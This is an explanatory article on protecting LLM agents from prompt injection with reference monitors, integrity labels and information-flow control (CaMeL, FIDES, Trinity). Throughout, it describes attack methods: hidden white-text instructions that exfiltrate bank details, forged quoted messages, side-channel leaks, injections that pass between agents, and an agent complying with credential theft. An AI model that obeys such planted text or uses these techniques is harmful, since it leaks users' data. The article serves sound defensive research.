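# Local reference monitors against prompt injection: what must be trusted besides the monitor

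## Prompt injection, reference monitors and the trusted computing base

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the attacker places text where the model will read it, such as an email, a web page or a tool's reply, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The usual result was a bad answer when models only produced text, but many can now send mail, run programs and move files, so an attack can lead to theft. One way to limit the damage is to assume that the model will sometimes follow such text, and to put a small piece of ordinary code between the actions it proposes and the outside world. This code is a reference monitor, an idea from the computer security of the early 1970s, if it checks every security-relevant request, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. A monitor can't protect anyone by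 itself because it depends on the software around it, and much of the evidence about that software comes from 2026 preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

### An email with a hidden instruction

In an invented example, Maria keeps the accounts of a small firm, and her assistant has tools to read her mailbox, fetch web addresses and send mail. She asks it to summarise a supplier's message about a late delivery. Below the signature is a paragraph in white text on a white background, which the model can read but Maria cannot see. It contains instructions to find the latest email with bank details in it and send the contents to an outside address before writing the summary. In a variant, the instructions are to fetch an address on the attacker's server with the bank details appended, so that the attacker can read them in the server's request log. In both versions, Maria receives her summary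 and does not notice the attack.

The assistant had permission to read, fetch and send, so no break-in was needed. The failure was that untrusted content (anything the model reads that an outsider could have written) determined how the assistant used those permissions.

The case has all three parts of what the developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outwards. Meta has based a rule of thumb on this, that an agent should have at most two of the three in any session without human approval. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, thinks such rules help limit the damage but warned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two.

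### Why the model cannot be its own guard

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, Maria's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The survey *SoK* (2026) notes that any part of that sequence can in principle influence the model's next action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups prompt injection with buffer overflows and SQL injection, in which attackers' data is also treated as instructions. Database programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a command before any user input goes into it, but natural language has no grammar that would allow the same solution.

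Following instructions found during a task can be useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a program loading new code while running. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and an agent summarising one software issue may sensibly decide to read a second issue that the first depends on. A model that ignored all instructions found this way would be safer but much less useful.

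Two preprints from 2026 argue, on quite different grounds, that better training cannot make a model completely reliable at telling the two apart.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a three-part proof that a property it calls Semantic-Faithful Control cannot be guaranteed. A model has this property if it makes its control decisions (whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory) with the same probabilities for any two pieces of untrusted text that mean the same thing and differ only in encoding. For example, one might be in plain text and the other in base64, or one might have a meaningless suffix.

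- Suppose someone tries to infer from the model's internal representations whether a token came from a trusted source. With equal odds beforehand, the best possible guesser errs with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$, where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the representations of trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if they have identical distributions. A word like "send" has the same initial embedding whoever wrote it, so there is overlap at the input. For the deeper layers Pant and colleagues assume it.
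- Untrusted tokens feed into the computation that produces control decisions. They have to, or the model could not summarise an email at all.
- Training covers finitely many ways of writing a thing and an attacker has endlessly many, so good behaviour on the first set guarantees nothing about the rest.

Therefore, no mechanism working only inside the shared representations can guarantee the property. A model could still resist nearly every attack in practice, and Pant and colleagues say they do not consider all mitigation futile. In their small test, two open models refused the harmful payload under all five attack techniques. The last step of the proof also goes slightly too far, since "the decision differs" does not follow from "training does not guarantee the same decision on an unseen variant". And the property is not quite the same as resistance to injection, since an assistant that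 obeyed the hidden paragraph in Maria's email under every possible encoding would satisfy it.

The list of designs to which the theorem does not apply is more useful here. Designs that put markers around untrusted text are still covered by the theorem, because the markers are tokens too and an attacker can type them. The theorem does not apply to an external policy engine, such as a reference monitor, that decides on tool calls outside the model and is not directly controlled by the model's hidden states.

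Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that separating instructions from data is the right goal. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should act on it depends on whether the claim of approval is true. They formalise the difficulty with two states of the world that look identical to the agent. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked what the agent sees. If the agent acts with probability $p$, it carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the legitimate request with probability $1-p$. These two error probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

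The theorem assumes that such a pair of states exists and does not prove that every deployment has one. A trusted check that tells the two states apart removes the problem for that pair. The theorem is not specific to neural networks, so a monitor outside the model that receives only the same unverifiable claims faces the same trade-off. Moving the decision into ordinary code does not help unless the code also gets better evidence.

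Their experiments suggest that the assistant lacks evidence of who wrote the text it reads. An attacking model rewrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to 15 revisions in each of three independent runs, until the assistant sent a message its user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, against 0.67% for the emails before rewriting. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, quoted further down the thread, which the assistant then treated as genuine. The same emails, reused without changes, worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The tests used real models, but the conditions favoured the attacker, which could read the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions told the assistant to send mail directly when appropriate and never to ask first, and any message sent counted as a success,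 whether or not it gave away data. Still, a host program that knows which text came from Maria's keyboard and which from her mailbox would not have mistaken a forged quotation for her instruction, though it would be no better at telling whether a department head had really approved a refund.

### How well models resist in practice

An earlier paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), still gives the best reason to distrust a defence tested only on old attacks. It tested 12 published defences, ranging from extra instructions in the prompt to adversarial training, with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the prompt-based defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of the adapted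 ones. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as an access check that the assistant had to complete before it could continue with the user's task.

Models have since become much better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Newer figures are not directly comparable because they come from a different test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, and 20.0% within 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

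The figure for repeated attempts matters most for somebody in Maria's position, because sending emails costs an attacker almost nothing. If the 5% rate held in real deployments, an attacker who tried a hundred variants on each of a thousand assistants would succeed against about fifty. Whether it would hold is uncertain, because resistance depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported, citing Anthropic's documentation, that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without extra safeguards, and 57.1% of the time with them.

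Anthropic itself concludes that protection in the model will never be 100% effective. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt contained instructions to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user gave the instructions, this was not strictly injection through untrusted content, and a model trained to follow its user had nothing suspicious to detect. Only limits on which files the agent could open and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

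### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to use the same computer at the same time. It worried about malicious users who had legitimate accounts and wrote programs to get at other people's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a mechanism that would check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism had to meet three requirements.

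The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because otherwise its checks can't be relied on. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in all cases. The second requirement implies that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so that program must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

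Anderson's example was a Honeywell machine whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. The operating system worked on the user's behalf without that confinement, so it was part of the security mechanism. At 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large for anyone to certify. A language model would be far harder to certify, because it has billions of parameters and no known analysis of them would meet Anderson's standard.

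Anderson also stated that a reference monitor assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that somebody protects the machines and the communication lines between them, and that the hardware works. For an assistant, the equivalent of identifying the user is knowing who wrote each piece of text.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that engineers still use. Two of them, economy of mechanism (keep the protection small and simple) and complete mediation (check every access), restate Anderson. Fail-safe defaults means granting access only by explicit permission, so a tool for which nobody has written a rule stays off. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its current task needs, so one that is summarising an email should not be able to send one. Separation of privilege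 means requiring two approvals for an important action, such as the assistant's proposal and Maria's confirmation. Least common mechanism means sharing as little machinery as possible between users. Open design means assuming that the attacker knows how the protection works, and psychological acceptability means designing an interface that people will use correctly.

### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

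The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of all components whose failure could break the security guarantee. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on it. A component is trustworthy when somebody has good evidence that it does its job, such as a proof or thorough testing. The library that parses Maria's email for her assistant is trusted even if nobody has ever looked at its code.

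What belongs to the TCB depends on the guarantee the firm wants. If the guarantee is that no mail goes to an address outside the firm's contact list, the TCB consists of the monitor, the list and the program that sends the mail, and it does not matter who wrote each text. A more flexible guarantee would let Maria write to anyone but prevent an outsider's text from causing a message to be sent. The TCB then also includes the component that records where each text came from.

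If a model makes the security decision, it becomes part of the trusted computing base, which Christodorescu and colleagues argue weakens any guarantee. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can search for the inputs that get through and use only those, which isn't possible with hardware that fails at random 1% of the time. The continuous representations inside a model make the search easier, and no one can prove that a model will always enforce a rule. They think provable defences that rely on a model in this way may be impossible.

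They see two further difficulties, neither of which ordinary code removes. The first is that an assistant's proper permissions change with each request, whereas a conventional program has a fixed purpose, so its developer can write down once what it may do. When Maria follows "summarise this" with "now reply to him", sending mail goes from suspicious to necessary while the supplier's text is still in the context. If a second model works out the new permissions, the TCB again includes a probabilistic component. The second difficulty is choosing where to check the assistant's actions. A monitor can judge a proposal to send a named file to a named address, but it has almost no information for judging a click at certain screen coordinates.

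### The parts of the application

A monitored assistant takes input from Maria's keyboard, her mailbox, the web and tool replies. The labelling step attaches an integrity label to each input, marking how far its source may direct actions. The labelled inputs pass through the monitor to the model. The model's proposed tool calls pass back through the monitor to the tool gateway, which has them checked and carries out the permitted ones in outside systems such as the mail server. The system also includes a policy, which sets out which actions are allowed, with which arguments and under which labels; a session store, which holds the conversation and any longer-term memory; the credentials for the mailbox and the mail server; and a log.

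The monitor is a model-boundary monitor because it controls both what enters the model, and under which label, and whether anyone may act on what the model proposes. Any proof about the monitor covers only those decisions and takes the labels and the policy as given. The host application, which is the program around the model and the monitor, does nearly everything else, including fetching the inputs, keeping the sessions, holding the credentials and running the tools.

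In Maria's case, the host labels her request as hers and the email as an outsider's. The model follows the hidden paragraph in the email and proposes to send the bank details to an unknown address. The monitor refuses because a rule forbids sending to unknown addresses once an outsider's text has entered the session. The gateway therefore does not send the bank details, and the log records the attempt. The hidden paragraph still influences the model, so its summary may be worthless.

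Experience also suggests that flaws are likely to be in the host. Looking back over two years of agent products, Anthropic found that mature components such as hypervisors and system-call filters had held, while the flaws were in the code its engineers had written around them. If the host joins Maria's request and the email into one string and labels it all as hers, the monitor will apply its rules correctly to mislabelled text. The same happens if the host saves the hidden paragraph in the assistant's memory and later reloads it as the assistant's own notes. And if a mail plug-in holds its own password and sends without going through the gateway, the monitor never checks the message. In all three cases the bank details leave the firm, and an audit of the monitor's code would find no mistake.

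## What a monitor at the model boundary decides and what can be proved

An auditor can only show that a monitor makes no mistakes by comparing it with a specification of what it should do. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an unusually precise specification, with a proof. The design copies the way organisations handle orders. A clerk acts on an instruction because of where it came from in the chain of command, and ignores a stray note worded as an order. Similarly, the monitor judges a text only by the channel through which it arrived, not by its content.

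### Four labels and five rules

Shkolnikov's system sorts inputs into four channels and gives each a fixed integrity label, which the paper calls a ring. SYSTEM is the operator's standing instruction, USER is the user's request, CONTENT is retrieved documents, and WEB is whatever comes back from tools and web pages. The labels rank in that order, with SYSTEM the most trusted. Five invariants, or rules that must always hold, govern them:

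1. A value derived from several inputs takes the meet of their labels, so mixing inputs never raises trust.
2. A label can rise only through an authority token that arrives separately from the content and that the content cannot forge.
3. An action may go ahead only if the meet of its controlling inputs reaches a fixed threshold.
4. Every write carries its own label, so a value cannot shed a low label by passing through an intermediate step.
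5. The operation, meaning the task the model is to perform, comes from the instruction with the highest label present.

The meet rule comes from Kenneth Biba's 1977 report on integrity in secure computer systems. Military secrecy rules keep secret information from reaching people without clearance, and Biba looked for rules that would keep unreliable information out of data that people depend on. In the strict version of his model, a trusted program may not read less trusted data, so Maria's assistant could not open an email. The low-water-mark version allows the program to read the data but gives the result the lower label. Shkolnikov uses this version because an assistant that cannot use outsiders' text gives worse answers.

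For each request, the monitor labels the operator's operation SYSTEM, labels any other input that proposes an operation according to its channel, and picks the highest-ranked proposal. It then takes the lower-ranked inputs in descending order of trust and has the model rewrite each one as plain statements of fact without commands, which Shkolnikov calls passivation. The model performs the operation on the rewritten inputs, and the monitor labels the answer with the meet of those inputs' labels. For each proposed action, the monitor computes the meet of the controlling inputs' labels and allows the action only if the result reaches the threshold. Ordinary code handles every step except the rewriting and the answer, which the model produces.

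### The supplier's email in numbers

The paper gives only an order, but numbers make the rule easier to follow: SYSTEM = 3, USER = 2, CONTENT = 1 and WEB = 0. Suppose the operator has given Maria's assistant a standing instruction to help with the accounts (3), Maria asks for a summary of the supplier's message (2), and the host passes the email in as a retrieved document (1). The label of the summary is

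$$\min(3, 2, 1) = 1.$$

If the assistant also consults the carrier's tracking page (0), the label falls to 0, even if every word of the summary is true.

Suppose the firm sets the threshold for sending mail at 2, so that the operator or the user may cause mail to be sent, but a document may not. Maria adds "and send the summary to Jonas", a colleague whose address she types herself. The standing instruction and her request control this action, so their meet is 2 and the message goes out. The hidden paragraph in the email calls for a different message, with the bank details, to an outside address. The email controls that action, so the meet is 1 and the monitor blocks it.

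The monitor allowed the message to Jonas only because it did not count the message's body, the summary with label 1, as a controlling input. If the body counted, the meet would be 1 and Maria could never forward a summary of anything an outsider wrote. Shkolnikov's algorithm avoids this by taking an action's authority from its "control inputs only" and treating the other inputs as operands, the material the action works on.

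Where that line falls can determine whether the monitor stops an attack. Suppose Maria's next request is "send the March statement to the address in his signature", and the attacker wrote the signature. If the monitor treats the address as an operand, only her request and the standing instruction count as controlling, and the statement goes to the attacker. If the address also counts as controlling, the monitor blocks the message.

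| Proposed action | Inputs that count as controlling | Meet | Result at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to Jonas | Standing instruction, Maria's request | 2 | Allowed |
| Send the bank details, as the hidden paragraph demands | The email | 1 | Blocked |
| Send the statement to an address copied from the email, with the address as mere data | Standing instruction, Maria's request | 2 | Allowed |
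| The same message, with the address as a controlling input | Standing instruction, Maria's request, the email | 1 | Blocked |

Both treatments of the address satisfy all five invariants. The algorithm takes the division between controlling inputs and operands as given, so someone has to classify each argument of each tool. The recipient of a message, the payee of a transfer and the path of a file to delete determine who gains or loses, so they should be controlling inputs. The wording of a message can usually be an operand. Treating the address as controlling also makes more work for Maria, who will have to type suppliers' addresses herself or confirm them through a trusted prompt that raises the label, even though most suppliers are honest.

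### What the proof covers

Shkolnikov checked the rules against 8,729 configurations of labelled inputs and found none in which a less trusted input changed the operation or authorised an action. This is a proof and not a sample, because with a finite set of labels and a limited number of inputs a program can try every case. A short lemma removes the limit on the number of inputs. For any labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_{n+1}$,

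$$\min(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n, \ell_{n+1}) \le \min(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n).$$

Adding an input never raises the meet, so an attacker whose email falls below the threshold cannot reach it by sending more emails.

The argument also works when labels do not form a single ranking, as with documents from two departments that have no authority over each other. The meet of two labels is then the greatest label no higher than either, and the monitor refuses the action if it cannot compare the meet with the threshold. Shkolnikov tuned and tested only the single ranking.

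The property is a form of noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Write $T$ for the trusted inputs and $U$ and $U'$ for any two sets of untrusted ones. For the choice of operation, the result is

$$\mathrm{op}(T, U) = \mathrm{op}(T, U').$$

If the operator has set the assistant to summarise, no email can change that task. For actions, the guarantee is weaker than full noninterference. An outsider's text cannot make the monitor permit an action it would otherwise refuse, but text among the controlling inputs can make it refuse an action it would otherwise permit, as the address in the supplier's signature did. Wrongly refusing an action is safer than wrongly permitting one, though an attacker could still use such refusals to disrupt the assistant's work.

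The guarantee about the operation is more useful when the operation is specific. "Summarise incoming mail" is specific, but under that instruction Maria can't have a message translated, because the operator's instruction outranks hers. A general assistant needs an instruction closer to "carry out the user's requests". The theorem still guarantees that this instruction stays fixed, but the model has to work out what Maria's requests are while the supplier's email is in its context.

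The proof does not depend on the model. Even a supplier who trained the model to recognise and evade passivation would gain no authority, because the monitor's decisions do not depend on the model's behaviour. Shkolnikov does assume that four parties are trustworthy and uncompromised: the operator, whoever assigns each input to its channel, the monitor, and the actuator, which carries out the actions.

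A correctly labeled request can also be hostile. The employee who pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code in Anthropic's exercise would have given the prompt a user's authority. Shkolnikov describes alternative labels that separate users' requests from data they paste, so the monitor could allow an action prompted by a request and deny the same action when prompted by pasted text. These labels would help only if the employee pasted the prompt as data.

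The theorem also does not cover the text of the answer. In one test, the operator asked for a summary of the relationship between two characters, and the system replied with a haiku because an injected instruction had asked for one. This did not violate the theorem, because the system took no action.

### What the tests measured

The text's resistance to injection therefore has to be measured. Shkolnikov used Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, without further training and protected it with two layers. Passivation removed commands from the inputs, and a wrapper then put each input in a block marked with its label and a random string that an attacker could not guess. On new material, the share of injections the system resisted rose from 27% to 94%. The gain was largest, from 3% to 89%, on attack templates from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel,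 banking and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data.

A second model, Gemma 4 31B, then wrote attacks against this defence. Each of three types of attacker had up to ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios. The defence resisted attack in 87% of scenarios (95% confidence interval 70% to 95%) both when the attacker had a reconstructed copy of the defence and when it saw only the outputs. The third type, which coordinated injections across several channels, did not succeed in any scenario.

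The defended model did 22 of 30 harmless tasks well (73.3%), compared with 23 (76.7%) for the undefended model, a ratio of 0.96. With so few tasks, this difference is compatible with either no loss of quality or a noticeable one.

The result also depends on how outputs are scored. It is 94% when Claude Opus 4.8 judges whether the output carried out the injected instruction, and a human rater who did not know the model's verdicts mostly agreed with them. A simple search for the word the attacker demanded gives 85%, because it also counts answers that quote the word while declining to obey as successful attacks. The tests left out encoded attacks such as base64, which Shkolnikov assigns to a separate input filter.

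None of eight attempts to inject an action succeeded, but this is weak evidence about how a live agent with a mailbox would behave, because the check computed the authority from the labels in each scenario without running a model. It only confirmed on eight more cases that the rule gives the intended answer, which the proof had already shown. The work is also a preprint by one independent researcher who attacked his own defence. He calls results of this kind only a floor, and has asked others to try to break the defence.

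### Hiding the email from the planner

The Jonas example assumed that the monitor could determine that Maria's request, and not the email, had led to the message. Shkolnikov can assume this because his design has no path from the model's answer to the actuator. In most agents, however, the model reads a tool's reply, chooses the next tool call, reads that reply and so on. Once the supplier's email is in the model's context, ordinary code cannot determine whether a proposal to write to Jonas came from Maria or from the attacker. The safe assumption is that everything in the context controls the call. The meet is then 1, and the monitor blocks Maria's message along with the attacker's.

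CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. Both build on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which a planning model receives the user's request and has access to tools, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted text without tool access.

In CaMeL, the planning model writes a short Python program before the email is opened. For Maria, the program would fetch the message, pass it to the quarantined model for a summary, and send the result to Jonas. The planning model never sees the email's text, which exists only as the value of a variable. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which, and checks a policy before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity plus a policy that the system enforces on every tool call. Control-flow integrity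 means that the agent can follow only paths already in the program, although the email's text may determine which of them it takes.

The policy is necessary because control-flow integrity does not protect arguments. If the program tells the quarantined model to extract an address from the supplier's signature and then sends a message to that address, the attacker can choose the recipient without changing the program. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as blocking exfiltration by design even when an injection alters a recipient's address, but this is true only if somebody has written a policy that covers the recipient.

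FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system labels every piece of data for both integrity and confidentiality. (The paper orders the labels in the opposite direction, so its join corresponds to the meet here.) When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or query the quarantined model about it. It can also open the variable, but the whole context then takes on the lower label, and the policy may forbid consequential actions from that point on.

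This arrangement allows different rules for different arguments, which is needed in the copied-address case. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool for which the decision to send and the recipient must come from a trusted context, while the message may contain material from a web search.

FIDES also has a compromise for tasks that depend on an email's content. If Maria asks the assistant to warn Jonas when the delivery is delayed past Friday, the planner needs information from the supplier's message. It can query the quarantined model with the output restricted to true or false, and a policy may allow actions based on that one bit. The attacker can still set the bit and cause a needless warning to Jonas, but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

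### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

Costa and colleagues do not claim noninterference. They prove a weaker confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the effect on stored data of one particular sequence of steps, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of that data which agree on everything public. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2),$$

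where $=_L$ means that the public parts are equal. Secret data cannot travel directly into a public place. The choice of steps may still depend on a secret, however, and an observer can learn from that choice. Suppose the assistant confirms an order to the supplier only if the firm's account holds enough to pay for it. The confirmation need not mention the balance for the supplier to learn something about it.

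They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would forbid nearly any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read a secret. Shkolnikov can use a stronger property because it applies only to an operation that the operator fixed in advance.

CaMeL leaks in similar ways. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a program that reads a secret number and fetches a harmless web page that many times. Every request complies with the policy, but whoever runs the web server can learn the number by counting the requests. An error that occurs only for some values of a secret reveals one bit each time. Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL trusts the user's first message completely and does not inspect the text the agent shows the user.

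All of these guarantees assume that the user's request and the tools' own code are trustworthy. CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the planning model is at least not malicious. A model with a planted backdoor could propose a harmful action in a context with no untrusted text, and an integrity check on the labels would not catch it.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model, and an attack that exploits knowledge of the agent's tools. A basic agent without policy checks let 152 injections through. With policy checks, none got through in any of the designs they tested. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting them by hand. The attack was fixed, so the result does not show how well the policies would hold up against someone looking for gaps in them. The researchers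 also say these policies did not check tool arguments, so the test provides little evidence about copied recipients.

The agents also completed fewer tasks. The table gives the percentage completed with no attack under way.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
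| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent sharply reduces its performance on banking and Slack tasks, and hiding untrusted text recovers part of the loss. Many of the remaining failures are intended. Several banking tasks consist of reading a file and doing what it says, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or opening data it didn't need. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

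*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the original CaMeL paper, reports that an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with the defence and 84% without it. Tallam and Miller quote 67% with the defence, probably from an earlier version. The CaMeL and FIDES figures come from different models and policies, so they do not show which design reduces task completion less.

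*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores are unfair because they leave out requests for human approval. In real use, an undefended agent stops to ask before doing anything consequential. The paper therefore counts the tasks that an agent finished with no human approval at all. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the basic agent managed 24.3%, because it had to ask about every consequential call, and FIDES managed 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, reached 59.1%. On this measure, the checks let agents finish more tasks without interrupting a person. The comparison assumes that security is the only reason to ask for approval, but firms may want a person to approve a large payment in any case.

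Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which raises the data's label. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But this is rather dangerous, because an endorsement applies to everything in the email. If Maria endorses the supplier's message after reading the visible part, she also endorses the white text.

### Whether deterministic enforcement is necessary and sufficient

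Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, make the boldest general claim for designs of this kind. They argue that deterministic enforcement outside the model is necessary for authorisation security, and that their Trinity architecture is sufficient for it. Authorisation security here means that the system takes no action and transfers no information that the policy would deny. Trinity combines a gate that accepts only actions from a finite list, labels that restrict where information may flow, and a separation between a planner that reads untrusted material and a worker that carries out approved actions. The paper sets targets for a future evaluation, such as fewer than 5% of legitimate actions blocked and a median delay under 50 milliseconds, but reports no results.

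Bhattarai and Vu's case for necessity is close to Pant and colleagues' argument against markers around untrusted text, which is that an attacker can fake any mark of origin that is itself text, so the mark has to come from a trusted component outside the model. The argument is persuasive if the aim is a guarantee against every possible input. A firm might instead accept a low rate of error, as it does with its staff, and rely on a resistant model and a person who approves payments. Bhattarai and Vu reject that standard because one successful attack can expose credentials. The disagreement is about how much risk is tolerable, which a theorem can't settle. Even a guarantee doesn't always need an elaborate monitor, since an assistant with no tool for sending mail can't send any.

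They offer a theorem to show that the gate is sufficient. An authorisation function takes an action, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny. If the function is deterministic and correct, contains no language model, and every action has to pass through it, then nothing the model outputs can cause an action that the function denies. The theorem is true, but it nearly restates the definition of a working gate. Meeting its conditions is the hard part, and they list a correspondingly long trusted computing base: a parser for proposed actions, the policy engine, the component that labels data and checks flows, the adapters that turn approved actions into real tool calls, and the log.

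Under one of their sample policies, a gate can be correct and still let an attack through. The policy denies access to confidential data if the *most recent* input was untrusted, unless the user confirms. Suppose Maria's assistant reads the supplier's email and then looks up today's date in an internal calendar. The most recent input is now trusted, so this rule no longer prevents the hidden paragraph from triggering access to the bank details. Under the meet rule, the label would have stayed at 1 because the email is still in the context.

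Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap by connecting several agents, each protected by CaMeL. In their demonstration with GPT-5.2, an attacker had planted an instruction in a database to email its data to an outside address. A coordinating agent received a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and it got the data from a database agent. The planted instruction did not reach either agent's planning model. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. Although every agent kept to its own plan, the planted instruction reached the notification agent's planning model, which added the email to its program.

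They also prove, under a mild assumption about what users may ask for, that any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data violates control-flow integrity as a whole. To prevent this, they propose a protocol that sends trusted instructions and untrusted values between agents in separate channels. On a benchmark they built from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the protocol. The benchmark's attacks evidently seldom exploited the gap, so the 0.2% rate doesn't show that CaMeL in each agent would stop an attacker who knows about it.

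These agents ran without any policy on arguments or recipients, and a rule against mailing outside addresses would have stopped the message. The experiment is therefore consistent with Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, which concerns only actions that the policy denies. But it shows that a system can be unsafe even if each of its agents has a sound monitor. Deterministic enforcement makes a system obey its policy if the labels are right and survive every handover. The policy may still allow something Maria would have forbidden, as the address in the signature showed.

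### Use in products

At least one large vendor now ships such a design. In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES had become part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES comes with the framework's core package, passes labels automatically through tool calls, and checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs.

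However, Agent Framework is a component for developers, not a finished assistant that someone like Maria could install. Whoever built her assistant with it would still have to make sure that the supplier's email was marked as untrusted when it came in and that the policy for sending mail covered the recipient. The announcement also says that most agents in production rely on a defensive prompt or a hand-written list of permitted tools. GitHub Copilot Chat, Microsoft's own programming assistant, follows the older practice that Kolluri and colleagues describe. In Visual Studio Code, it makes read-only tool calls without asking and has the user approve the others.

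## Running the monitor on the same machine as the agent

Whoever builds Maria's assistant can run the monitor on her computer or have a security company host it. A hosted monitor would receive each email or proposed action and return a verdict. A local monitor gives the firm control of the code, the labels and the log, and it can check actions without sending the bank details to an outside service. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, rejects hosted scanners because a business that isn't allowed to send regulated data outside can't send it to a hosted scanner.

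The disadvantage of a local monitor is that the agent may be running on the same computer under the same user account. The agent can then open and change whatever that user can, which may include the monitor's settings. Operating systems protect users from one another much better than they protect one user's programs from each other.

### How much protection agents have inside

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared today's agents with operating systems. Ring 0 is the hardware privilege level at which an operating system's core runs, and is unrelated to Shkolnikov's rings. The title refers to it because whatever the model outputs runs by default with the user's full authority. The researchers took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in product documentation, source code and research papers. Only 11 had an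 equivalent. Of the rest, 65 were missing, mostly protections such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and tamper-proof records. The other 40 included functions that exist but depend on the model for their protection.

The researchers then ran 13 experiments on three command-line programming agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms for which the documentation did not show whether code enforced a boundary or the model was only instructed to respect it. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven and changed the verdict for two from missing to partly present. The agents generally checked access in individual tools, not around the whole process.

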